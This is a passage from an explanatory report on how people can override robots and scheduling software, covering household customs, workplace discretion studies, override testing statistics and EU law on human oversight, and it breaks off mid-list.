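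Designers could decide which customs a robot will follow, but their judgement would then replace the household's. A manufacturer that dislikes swearing could sell a robot that ignores any order containing a swear word, imposing its manners on people who never agreed to them. Under the IEEE guidelines, universal human rights should limit which local norms a robot adopts. A user can personalise how often a care robot checks on them, but can't have it use derogatory language about a social group. Most customs are well within that limit, so it leaves many disagreements unsettled.

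Less depends on these arguments if the robot applies customs to its own conduct and does not enforce them on people. It can serve the eldest person first because the host asked it to. But if a hungry child takes a dumpling before the eldest person has started, the robot should let the child's parents deal with it. If a household's custom is for women to eat after the men, and a woman asks for her dinner now, the robot should bring it. Some hosts will see this as taking sides, and to a degree it is, but withholding her food would also be taking sides and would leave her hungry.

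A person should be able to tell the robot to break a custom in any of these cases:

- They set the rule themselves.
- The custom governs what the robot does to them, such as touching them or entering their room.
- Following it would injure somebody or keep them from food, medicine or help.
- It would make the robot take part in demeaning or excluding them.

In other cases, the robot should ask whoever set the rule.

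An emergency is the clearest case for letting people make exceptions to customs. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot carrying an emergency drug to a doctor, when politeness matters less than getting there. Any staff member should be able to tell such a robot to stop giving way to people. But some customs also prevent injuries. There may be no natural reason to keep to one side of a corridor, but once everybody does, a robot on the wrong side could collide with people coming round the corner. The emergency robot can skip courtesies, but it should still keep to its side.

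*Feats without Heroes* presents a harder case, in which a care-home resident in agony begs a robot for a painkiller a few hours before it is due. The rules forbid the robot from giving medication without a doctor's direct consent. The doctor has said that an early dose would do no harm, but has not authorised anyone to give one and will be away for two hours. The paper suggests that relieving the resident's agony may matter more than following the rule.

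The robot should probably not make that decision alone. The consent rule protects residents from wrong doses, which can kill, whereas breaking a custom such as the order of serving soup does little harm. The robot also can't tell whether this pain has a new cause that the painkiller would hide. It can try to get the resident relief another way, by calling the nurse on duty at once and asking her to find another doctor.

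Most bad customs are less dramatic and outlast the people who wanted them. The six-month check on the host's rule gives the family a chance to drop it. Even the grandfather may have wanted for years to do so. The robot could ask each of them separately whether they still want the eldest person served first, and report only the total, so that nobody has to be the first to object at the table.

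## Keeping workers' discretion when robots set the plan

A family can decide how its robot serves dinner, but at work the employer usually decides, often through software that assigns the next task to both robots and staff. A warehouse picker may have to take items from whichever robot arrives, in the order the software sets, and a nurse has to unload the medicine robot when it arrives. Perhaps surprisingly, people in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted less say in the plan.

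### When people would rather let the robot plan

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, describes a small factory set up in a laboratory. A team of three assembled a Lego model from eight kits of parts. For each kit, somebody had to fetch and inspect the parts and somebody had to build with them. The participant and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, could each do both jobs. The third member, a wheeled robot, could only fetch.

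Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, they assigned all the jobs themselves. In another, they chose only their own jobs and left the rest to the robot. In the third, the robot assigned everything with a scheduling program. The researchers expected people to like choosing only their own jobs best.

| Who assigned the jobs | Average time to assign | Average time to assemble | Total |
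|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| Both | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The team worked fastest when the robot assigned all the jobs, and people were also most willing to work with it again under that arrangement. They were least willing when they had to assign all the jobs themselves. One participant called planning for three "a headache". Another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", but most preferred to have the robot assign the jobs.

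Planning accounted for 285 of the 347 seconds that the robot saved. The participants had to plan on a blank sheet of paper, using expected times for sixteen jobs, and they had never done it before. They may have been glad to escape a chore without being glad to give up authority. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that practice might have made participants quicker.

The robot also contributed little besides planning, since it took two minutes to fetch a kit, longer than most people need. In a second experiment, 24 other participants worked with a person instead of the robot. This person fetched kits just as slowly and pretended to do the planning, which the same program did. Participants' ratings then depended much less on who assigned the jobs. Perhaps people found the robot useful only when it planned, but valued the human colleague either way.

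The participants were students and young professionals who came for one 90-minute session, and no robot threatened their jobs. The researchers had timed each participant beforehand and nothing unexpected happened, so the scheduling program had all the information it needed. The experiment therefore didn't test situations where a worker has information the program lacks, such as a nurse who knows about a death on the ward. Under all three arrangements, the program also set the order of the jobs and told people when to start each one, so the experiment can't show whether people mind a machine setting their order and pace, which may matter a great deal over years of eight-hour shifts.

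A few participants suggested an untested arrangement in which the robot assigns jobs and a person can override it if they become overwhelmed or bored.

### Which decisions people mind losing

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) looked at a more physical kind of control. The title refers to a 1951 list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Going by that list, people should decide where to polish a damaged fan blade, and a machine should supply the steady pressure.

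In the experiment, 26 people held handlebars attached to a robot arm with a rotary tool. They removed dark patches from a screen under clear plastic by moving the tool over each patch and pressing down. Pressing where there was no patch created new damage. Everyone tried four ways of dividing the work with the robot. In one, the robot did all of it, but the researchers had programmed it to stray off the patch now and then, and the participant had to press a button to prevent damage.

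| Who moved the tool | Who pressed down | Felt autonomy (1 to 21) | Felt usefulness (1 to 21) | Frustration (0 to 100) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 20.5 | 19 | 24 | 110 seconds |
| Person | Robot | 18.5 | 18 | 29 | 113 seconds |
| Robot | Person | 6.5 | 9 | 66 | 109 seconds |
| Robot | Robot, with the person supervising | 4.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 91 seconds |

Handing the pressing to the robot lowered people's sense of autonomy by a median of 2 points, while handing over the movement lowered it by a median of 14. Mol and colleagues suggest that whoever moves the tool directs the task by deciding where the work happens, while the force only determines how intense the work is at that spot.

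People disliked supplying the effort while the robot chose the path, but low autonomy doesn't explain their frustration. They felt about as little autonomy when the robot did everything, and that was when they were least frustrated. They rated that arrangement second best overall, after the one in which they moved the tool and the robot pressed.

The same interpretation fits the Lego experiment, where the robot might assign someone a kit but let them build it in their own way. People seem to hand over planning readily to a competent machine, but to mind much more when a machine directs their movements while they do the hard work. Nurses would probably be happy for software to decide which ward gets its medicines first, but might be less happy with a robot that needs unloading while they are helping a patient to the toilet.

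That conclusion relies on two short experiments. Mol and colleagues had only four women among their participants, and their questionnaire on autonomy was new. Supervising a robot for a few minutes is also easier than supervising one for months, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about control rooms.

### What happens when workers override software

Discretion also has to be good for the work. The best evidence comes from people who depart from a computer's instructions or recommendations about boxes, stock and prices, and none of it involves overriding a robot's motion.

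In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. According to slides by the researcher Imdahl, about three quarters of their box changes were to a larger box, and packing took about 50 per cent longer.

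Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these deviations. Sometimes the packer has a better solution because they have information the software lacks. They might see that a coat will squash, for example. At other times the instruction is too complicated to follow exactly, or the packer doesn't want to try. Fitting nine items into the smallest possible box can be difficult, and using a larger box is easier.

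At Alibaba, the researchers wrote software that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a trial that randomly assigned orders to the old or new software, workers moved 23.8 per cent of these packages to a larger box under the new software, compared with 29.5 per cent under the old. The average packing time for these packages was also 4.5 per cent lower. The instructions evidently caused some of the delay that had seemed to come from workers' deviations.

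In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average when they overrode a data-driven tool. Their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This may be because the tool had less sales history for the newer products, so the merchants had more to add.

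*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research at another large retailer, reports a similar pattern. Managers improved on the software's forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain. They made the forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

A person and a program can also do better together. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes software at an aluminium retailer that learned each salesperson's pricing habits and showed them the price those habits implied. The salespeople could still charge what they liked. Profits were 11 per cent higher on the quotes where they saw the software's price than on the others.

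Removing people altogether has its own dangers. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes unsupervised pricing programs. One offered a textbook for $23 million, and another priced thousands of products at a penny.

These results fit the theory of when a robot should obey, which gives a person's order the most weight when the robot's model leaves something out. But they don't carry over directly to robots, because a merchant has time to think and a badly chosen box is unlikely to hurt anyone. Someone overriding a moving robot is likely to have less time, and the override can prevent an injury, which sales figures wouldn't show.

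#### How little control people will settle for

In laboratory and online experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could use their own judgement or a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn small bonuses for accuracy.

Only 32 per cent of people chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they could change nothing. That rose to 71 per cent when they could adjust predictions by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68 per cent when the limit was 2.

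The limits also helped accuracy. In a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who ignored it. People were about as satisfied with limited adjustment as with unlimited.

An employer could take this finding as good advice or as a trick. Changes of up to 2 percentiles hardly affect the result, yet many people accepted the model once they were allowed to make them. If a hospital let nurses delay the medicine robot by up to thirty seconds, they might like the robot better, but it would still drive through the day room.

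### Working out which overrides to encourage

An average can hide both good and bad overrides, as it did at the car-parts retailer. Suppose the staff of a hospital override its medicine robots' plans 100 times in a month. Sixty of the overrides save 4 minutes each, and forty cost 3 minutes each:

net gain = 60 × 4 − 40 × 3 = 240 − 120 = 120 minutes

A manager who looked only at the forty bad ones might ban overrides and lose two hours a month. Leaving everything alone would keep the two hours but also the waste. To do better, the hospital has to sort the overrides by kind. The figures might look like this:

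| What the person did | Overrides | Saved 4 minutes | Cost 3 minutes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered the robot away from a blocked route or a room in use | 40 | 38 | 2 | 146 minutes |
| Changed the order of deliveries | 30 | 16 | 14 | 22 minutes |
| Sent the robot away until later | 30 | 6 | 24 | −48 minutes |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 120 minutes |

A successful override saves 4 minutes and a failed one loses 3, so a kind of override saves time on average when more than 3 in 7, or 43 per cent, succeed. Overrides to avoid blocked routes succeed 95 per cent of the time, so the hospital should make them as easy as possible. Overrides that send the robot away succeed only 20 per cent of the time, and without those thirty overrides the net gain would rise from 120 to 168 minutes.

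Changing the order of deliveries succeeded in 16 of 30 cases, or 53 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 72 per cent, so thirty cases are too few to show whether it is above or below 43 per cent. The hospital should collect more cases before it changes anything.

Measuring what an override saved is also harder than the table suggests. The robot's log records the route it took, but not how long the original plan would have taken. For a blocked corridor, someone can estimate this from the map. For the order of deliveries, the hospital could use Alibaba's method and run a trial in which staff reorder deliveries themselves on randomly chosen days and ask the pharmacy to do it on the others. The comparison should cover every ward's waiting time, because speeding up one ward's deliveries may delay another's. The hospital should not randomise access to the stop button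 or a nurse's power to keep the robot out of a room.

Time is also only one measure of an override. The two detours that added 3 minutes may have spared a family an intrusion. The 24 nurses who sent the robot away at a net loss of time may have been with patients, in which case the 3-minute delay let them keep their attention on those patients. Before discouraging an override, a manager should ask the staff why they use it. If most of the thirty overrides happened at lunchtime, the hospital can send the robot at another time, just as Alibaba changed its instructions.

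### How discretion disappears while the button remains

All this depends on people feeling free to use the override. A company can leave it in place but make the consequences of using it bad enough that workers avoid it.

A warehouse picker with a target of 120 items an hour, or one every 30 seconds, might notice a loose box on top of a passing robot and think there is a 1 in 10 chance that it will fall. If it falls, it will close an aisle and the warehouse will lose an hour of work. Stopping the robot to push the box back takes 2 minutes.

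expected saving to the warehouse = 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 4 minutes

The warehouse would gain if the worker stopped the robot whenever the chance of the box falling exceeded 1 in 30. But a 2-minute stop puts her four items behind her target, and she loses nothing if the box falls in somebody else's aisle, so she lets the robot go. If she also gets a warning after three stops in a shift, she will save her stops for dangers to herself. She may not even have looked at the box, because handling the item takes 25 of her 30 seconds.

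The target has lowered the chance that she will step in unasked, which the earlier discussion of handovers called her override propensity. A designer would be wrong to count on her as a safeguard, even though the button works.

Research on algorithmic management, in which software does some of a manager's job, describes similar pressures. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used such systems or other decision software. For five of them, including two crew members at a chain and a supply chain analyst, the software's output had become the default that everyone was expected to follow, and following it needed no explanation. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

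A rule like that discourages the overrides that depend on a hunch. In the hospital example, an override is worth making if it has at least a 43 per cent chance of helping, but a nurse who expects to have to defend her decision may want to be 90 per cent sure. The log makes this worse if managers use it for discipline, because it records each override that turned out badly but not the times when somebody should have stepped in and didn't.

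Penalties can also lead workers to hide their deviations from the plan. One crew member told Lee and colleagues that after someone came in to check whether staff were following the system, they followed it for a while, then went back to doing what they wanted. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Cheon and Erickson of warehouse workers who played "work games", getting round the measurements while appearing to comply. The employer then loses the information it needs to improve the plan, because the records make the plan appear to work.

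Sometimes nobody in the building can grant an exception. Two bank managers in Lee and colleagues' study described applicants whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. They thought the software had misjudged these people, but they could do little to add the facts or change the result, and they still had to explain the refusal to the customer. Similarly, a ward manager who can't alter the robot's schedule can only sympathise with a nurse who complains about it or tell the nurse to comply.

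Lee and colleagues' sample was small, and the systems they studied were software, not robots. The hospital study by Mutlu and Forlizzi suggests that staff with a robot face a form of the same problem. As Boinot summarises it, the post-natal unit that got on well with the delivery robot had a maintenance worker who didn't have to move patients and was always there to load the linen. With that worker available, the robot's timetable had little effect on anyone else. The busier oncology staff had the same machine and presumably the same controls, but they lacked the time to deal with it when it suited them. Boinot concludes that designers should fit a robot to the working culture of each unit rather than to the organisation as a whole.

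### Why employers limit overrides

Employers have good reasons to want people to follow the plan, most obviously money. Miller (2020), *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year from Alibaba's new packing software. Robots are also expensive. According to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, the owner of the company that makes Moxi, a hospital delivery robot, expects each hospital to bring in between $200,000 and $400,000 a year. A hospital paying that much won't want the robot to spend the afternoon outside a day room.

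An override can also cause trouble for people who had no part in it. The supply chain analyst in Lee and colleagues' study complained that when somebody ignores the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else". If a nurse holds the medicine robot for 5 minutes and it still has six wards to visit, she adds a total of 30 minutes to those wards' waits. She notices only the time she gained, and staff on the other wards don't know why the robot is late.

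People may also use their discretion unfairly or unwisely. In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, when participants could choose their own jobs, they gave themselves about 12 per cent more work than the robot would have given them, which may have slowed the team. One participant liked the robot's planning because it kept the team leader's ego out of it. A charge nurse who can reorder deliveries might favour her friends' patients without realising it.

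### Limits that leave room for judgement

Employers can resolve some of these conflicts by changing the plan. When staff keep departing from an instruction in the same way, that is a reason to check the instruction first. For the remaining conflicts, the right limit depends on the kind of override.

The nurse at the bedside should control when the robot approaches and where it stands, because people mind losing that kind of control and she can see things the robot can't. The software can keep control of the delivery order, but she might be able to delay the robot by up to 5 minutes, or swap her ward with the next one, without giving a reason. If she wants a longer delay, the screen could show her that six wards will wait and that one of them needs a drug by noon. If she still wants the delay, the pharmacy could send that drug another way.

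Such a cap would be wrong for overrides that depend on what is happening in a room. Closing the day room until six o'clock requires an override that lasts for hours, so a 5-minute limit would leave the nurse without real control. An employer can check for this by listing the problems staff actually meet and asking whether the permitted changes are big enough to solve them. Safety stops should have no limit.

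In the warehouse, the simplest fix is to pause the picker's clock whenever she stops a robot. If her target covers only the time when the robots are running, pushing back the loose box won't count against her. Some people will then stop robots to get a rest. If that becomes common, the target may be too high, and a supervisor can talk to anyone who does it constantly. Many needless stops would be acceptable in this example, since each one wastes 2 minutes and a fallen box wastes 60.

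After an override, staff could give their reason with one tap on a list that includes "not sure, it looked wrong". Asking beforehand would slow down urgent overrides. The people who improve the plan and those who check that the robot meets safety rules need these records, but managers should not use them to punish honest mistakes. Asking the same question about a random sample of instructions that staff followed would also help. A nurse might then report that the robot's delivery went smoothly but upset a family. Such reports would show the hospital some cases where staff should have overridden the robot, and workers would no longer have to explain themselves only when they disagree.

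Lee and colleagues recommend letting workers see and challenge patterns of decisions as well as single ones. One crew member wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar. Seeing a month of assignments on the staff-room wall might have answered that, but an explanation of a single shift could not. The researchers also found that software had replaced conversations where people asked questions and negotiated exceptions, so a workplace may need to set aside time for such conversations.

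Somebody at such a meeting has to be able to change the system. Georgadarellis and colleagues concluded that hospital robots currently suit background work best, and that wider use depends on designs that fit the way nurses work. The people on the ward are the ones who know whether a design fits. If they agree that the robot always comes at the worst time, the ward manager should be able to move its round to two o'clock the same day, without waiting for the manufacturer.

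## Testing that an override works and meets the law

When the ward manager moves the robot's round to two o'clock, she assumes it will come at two, and a nurse who presses the stop button assumes the robot will stop. Before the hospital starts using the robot, somebody should test these assumptions with the people who will work around it. They have to be able to find the control, understand it, use it in time, get the result they wanted and restart the robot safely. A demonstration by the manufacturer's engineer is poor evidence that they can, because the engineer already knows where the button is and when to press it.

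### Turning requirements into tests

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into 21 kinds. Only 11 are about overriding a robot or shutting it down, compared with 35 about showing people its status. One of the 11, from a report by the American research organisation MITRE, requires that an operator can override the automation and take partial or full manual control "to achieve operational goal states". A medicine-delivery robot with only a stop button would fail this requirement, because stopping the robot doesn't get the medicines delivered.

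Like most in the collection, that requirement is too general to test. A tester needs to know who will use the control, in what situation and how quickly. The table gives possible tests for the medicine robot. The first requirement comes from the EU's Machinery Regulation (Council of the EU, 2023), and the others come from Mavridou and colleagues' collection. The time limits are illustrative, and a hospital should set its own before testing.

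| Requirement | Origin | A test that the robot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the emergency stop clearly and reach it quickly | EU | A visitor who has never seen the robot presses stop within 5 seconds of hearing a shout |
| The robot gives the operator enough information to intervene effectively | MITRE | After looking at the screen for 5 seconds, a nurse knows where the robot is going and when its most urgent drug is due |
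| The operator can override the robot and still achieve the goal | MITRE | A nurse who last used the controls six months ago sends the robot away from the day room within 10 seconds, and the medicines arrive on time |
| Past a safety threshold, the robot takes protective action or asks the operator to take control safely | NASA | Testers cover the front sensor, and the robot stops within 1 second |
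| After a failure, the robot resumes only when somebody deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace | ISO | With a dummy's hand under the chassis, clearing the fault does not move the robot |

A robot could meet the NASA requirement by asking for help from an operator who is busy in another room, so the test should include an operator who never answers. The requirement also applies only when the robot has crossed a safety threshold, and driving into a room full of mourners may not cross one. The hospital therefore has to test the nurse's override separately.

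### What to measure

Suppose the hospital stages 100 situations in which somebody ought to step in, and also watches the robot for 200 hours of ordinary work. The results might look like this:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to safe state | From when the danger becomes visible to when the robot reaches its safe state | Usually under 4 seconds; slowest 9 seconds |
| Needed interventions that people made | Situations where somebody stepped in ÷ situations that called for it | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
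| Attempts that succeeded | Overrides with the intended result ÷ overrides attempted | 63 ÷ 70 = 90% |
| False-stop rate | Needless stops ÷ hours of operation | 6 in 200 hours |
| Harm from the override itself | Overrides that hurt somebody, delayed an urgent drug or blocked an exit ÷ overrides attempted | 2 ÷ 70 = 3% |

People tried to override the robot in 70 of the 100 situations and succeeded in 63. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that 90 per cent of overrides succeed, although only 63 of the 100 situations ended as they should have. Observers have to count the 30 situations in which nobody tried to intervene, because the robot's log doesn't record them. A better button would help with the 7 failed attempts, but the 30 missed ones depend on override propensity, and an earlier alert might help more.

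The measured time to a safe state also depends on when the clock starts. Starting it when somebody presses the button leaves out the time they spent noticing the danger and reaching the control. Testers should record the time before the press as well as the time after it. They should also report the slowest result, since an average of 3 seconds could include one stop that took 9.

Test results need to include the false-stop rate alongside the other measures because a designer can improve those measures by making the robot stop too readily. A robot that halts at any sound resembling "stop" will miss few real warnings, but it will also halt at similar sounds from a television. Staff who have to reset it ten times a shift may start doing so without checking the floor first.

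### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers press the stop button 300 times and it works every time. If it really failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 per cent

A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials without a failure:

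| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut is rough for small numbers. For the 12 successful stops in the Siemens test cell, the exact limit is 22 per cent.

If one trial fails, the testers need 473 trials in all to support the same 1 per cent claim. They have to decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Otherwise they could keep running trials until the figures happened to look good.

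Even a 1 per cent failure rate may be far too high. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 robots and people need to stop each one in an emergency ten times a year, that rate means 100 failed stops a year. Trials can't realistically confirm the very low failure rates that engineers calculate for a stop circuit, and there is no such calculation for how often a frightened visitor will fail to find the button.

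The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. If ten nurses each press the button 30 times, the hospital has tested the button 300 times, but it has tested whether a nurse can find the button only ten times, because they all know where it is after the first attempt. To support a claim of 1 per cent about first-time users, the hospital would need 300 different people.

The result also holds only for the conditions tested. If 280 of the 300 trials had a good wireless signal and 20 had none, those 20 support only the claim that the failure rate without a signal is below 14 per cent. If the floor was always dry, the 300 trials provide no evidence about stopping on a wet floor.

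### Testing for situations nobody planned for

Developers can't write a fair test of the unforeseen, because anything they put in the test is something they have foreseen. Other people have to write the scenarios and keep them secret from the developers. On a ward, these could be nurses, porters, cleaners and the chaplain, each of whom sees different things go wrong. They should write down what would count as a good outcome for each scenario before the test is run. Otherwise the developers may decide afterwards that it was acceptable for the robot to wait in the doorway.

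If the staff write 40 scenarios, the hospital could use 20 in the first round and save the other 20 until the developers have made changes. Once the developers have seen a scenario, they can design for it, so success on it no longer indicates how the robot copes with surprises. A good score on the second 20 is encouraging, but the hospital can't use it to estimate how often the robot will cope in future, because the situations the staff could imagine aren't a random sample of what will happen.

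The people taking part matter as much as the scenarios. The experts whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed wanted requirements to allow for fatigue and differences in behaviour and attention, instead of assuming that people always comply. A hospital that tests with alert, trained volunteers makes that assumption. It should include visitors who have had no instructions, each of whom can be a first-time user only once. It should also test nurses near the end of a night shift, with their hands full, and compare their results with those from the start of a shift.

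People who know that the robot is about to misbehave will watch it closely, so a more realistic test hides one failure in two hours of ordinary work. This is slow, since each session gives only one result, but it is much closer to the conditions in which Bainbridge expected people to miss things.

Participants from outside the designers' culture can reveal two kinds of problem. They may misunderstand the controls, for example because a symbol or hand signal means something else to them. Or they may understand the controls but feel unable to use them, as a junior nurse might if overriding the robot would seem to contradict a senior doctor. A test would miss this second problem if a researcher told people to press the button. These participants should also help to write the scenarios and judge the outcomes, because the developers may not notice when the robot has offended someone.

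Testers should cut the robot's communications at the worst moments, such as after a nurse orders it to take the corridor but before it confirms. She needs to be able to tell whether it received the order. Testers should then restore the link, because an old order may arrive late. If somebody told the robot to move ten minutes ago and a patient is now sitting on the floor in front of it, the robot must not set off when the link returns. The Machinery Regulation requires that neither losing a connection nor regaining it creates a hazard.

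### What European law requires

Two EU laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, deal with overriding robots. As of December 2026, the main override provisions of both are not yet in effect.

#### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. It covers most robots in factories and warehouses, and would normally cover the medicine robot too. It generally excludes road vehicles, such as driverless taxis, and many electrical household appliances, so a home robot may fall under other rules.

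Some of its requirements concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which changes through machine learning. People must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe, and the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether an operator or the machine itself makes them. The nurse could therefore close the day room until six o'clock, but she could not teach the robot to rush past patients.

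For moves that a person directs, the manufacturer should define that space broadly enough to include places like the storeroom where the nurse pushes the robot during a resuscitation.

It is unclear which robots count as self-evolving. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that the term may include robots whose models stop learning before sale, if training taught those models to respond flexibly to new inputs. Under this reading, most robots that run on a vision-language model would qualify. Intertek sells certification services, and its interpretation isn't binding.

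The Regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which works without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that alerts a remote supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. A technician in another building could therefore use the function to move the medicine robot out of a doorway, but not to send it round by the corridor to finish its deliveries. The nurse could still do that with ordinary controls on the ward.

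The supervisor must also be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, before giving any of these orders. This requirement is sensible for starting the robot, but read literally, it would also prevent a remote stop when the camera has failed, which is when a supervisor might most want one. The emergency stop is a separate control and must work at all times.

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

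Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text of Article 14. The article applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to:

- decide not to use the system in a particular situation
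- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no time limits. Another article requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance. A claim such as "a failure rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence" would suit that rule.

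The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because the supporting standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes some software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, so Article 14 could apply to a warehouse's scheduling system before it applies to AI in any regulated product.

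Under the same amendments, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 will still apply directly to some robots that are medical devices, such as a surgical robot with an AI safety component, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale.

A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a surgical robot before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

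| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical robots | Factory arms, warehouse robots, hospital delivery robots | Some surgical robots and other regulated products, but not machinery |
| Who can intervene | Operators, and remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines | People assigned to oversee the system |
| Starts | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |

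#### What the law leaves out

Neither law requires a robot to adapt to local customs. The Machinery Regulation comes closest in its section on ergonomics, which requires some robots to respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and to explain their planned actions and reasons to operators. The AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to reflect the geographical and behavioural setting where people will use it. A robot developed with such data might learn a region's customs, but the requirement doesn't give a family the right to change how the robot behaves at dinner.

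The AI rules probably wouldn't cover the medicine robot's route through the day room at all. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that AI which only assists users or optimises performance won't automatically count as high-risk if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. Software that picks the quickest route fits that description, and disturbing a bereaved family isn't normally a safety risk. A hospital that wants the nurse to be able to redirect the robot should therefore write that requirement into the purchase contract, along with the tests the robot has to pass.

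The laws also don't give bystanders a general power to send a robot away. Article 14 gives its powers to people with an oversight role, which a relative in the day room doesn't have. The laws don't require exceptions to expire either.

### What to record after an override

An override is also a test that nobody planned, and a good record lets the hospital learn from it. The record should start before the person stepped in, because afterwards it is hard to work out what the robot was about to do. For the medicine robot, it could include:

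- the robot's position, speed, software version and planned route, with its sensor data from the previous 30 seconds
- any alert, when it appeared and who received it
- the person's role, what they did and the reason they gave
- when the robot reached a safe state, and any harm or delay that followed
- who restarted it, and whether the override left a new rule in force

Sensor data from a ward may show patients, so the hospital should limit who can see it and delete it once nobody needs it.

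The law requires less than this. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of data about any "intervention" and of new versions of safety software, kept available for five years after each upload. It also requires some machines to keep data for one year on safety decisions made by software. Both records exist only to demonstrate compliance to the authorities.

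A hospital shouldn't assume that the five-year log will include the nurse's overrides. Elsewhere the Regulation uses "intervention" to mean tampering with software or changing it, and manufacturers treat the logging rule as a cybersecurity rule. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) complained that the rule was unclear and asked the Commission to postpone it, but the July 2026 amendments did not.

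Another NASA requirement in Mavridou and colleagues' collection is that a robot make its records available to both the crew and ground support staff. The equivalent on a ward would be to let nurses, as well as managers and the manufacturer, see the log. Otherwise, managers could use it to discipline staff who cannot check what it contains.

### When the person in control had no real chance to act

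Suppose a remote supervisor is responsible for 20 medicine robots. One is moving at 1.5 metres per second when its sensors fail to recognise a patient sitting on the floor. An alert about a faulty sensor appears when the patient is 3 metres away. The supervisor needs 4 seconds to find the right camera picture and see the danger, while the robot would travel 6 metres. Reacting and braking take another 1.9 metres, as in the earlier stopping example, so the robot would need almost 8 metres to stop.

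The accident report may still state that the supervisor failed to stop the robot. He had a working button and the authority to press it, so he was formally in control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The supervisor takes the blame, while the people who designed the alert or gave him 20 robots to watch avoid it.

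The idea of meaningful human control offers a way to examine such cases. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 in a report on autonomous weapons, and it later spread to other kinds of AI. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their account of it on an older theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they can call their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions:

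- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation.
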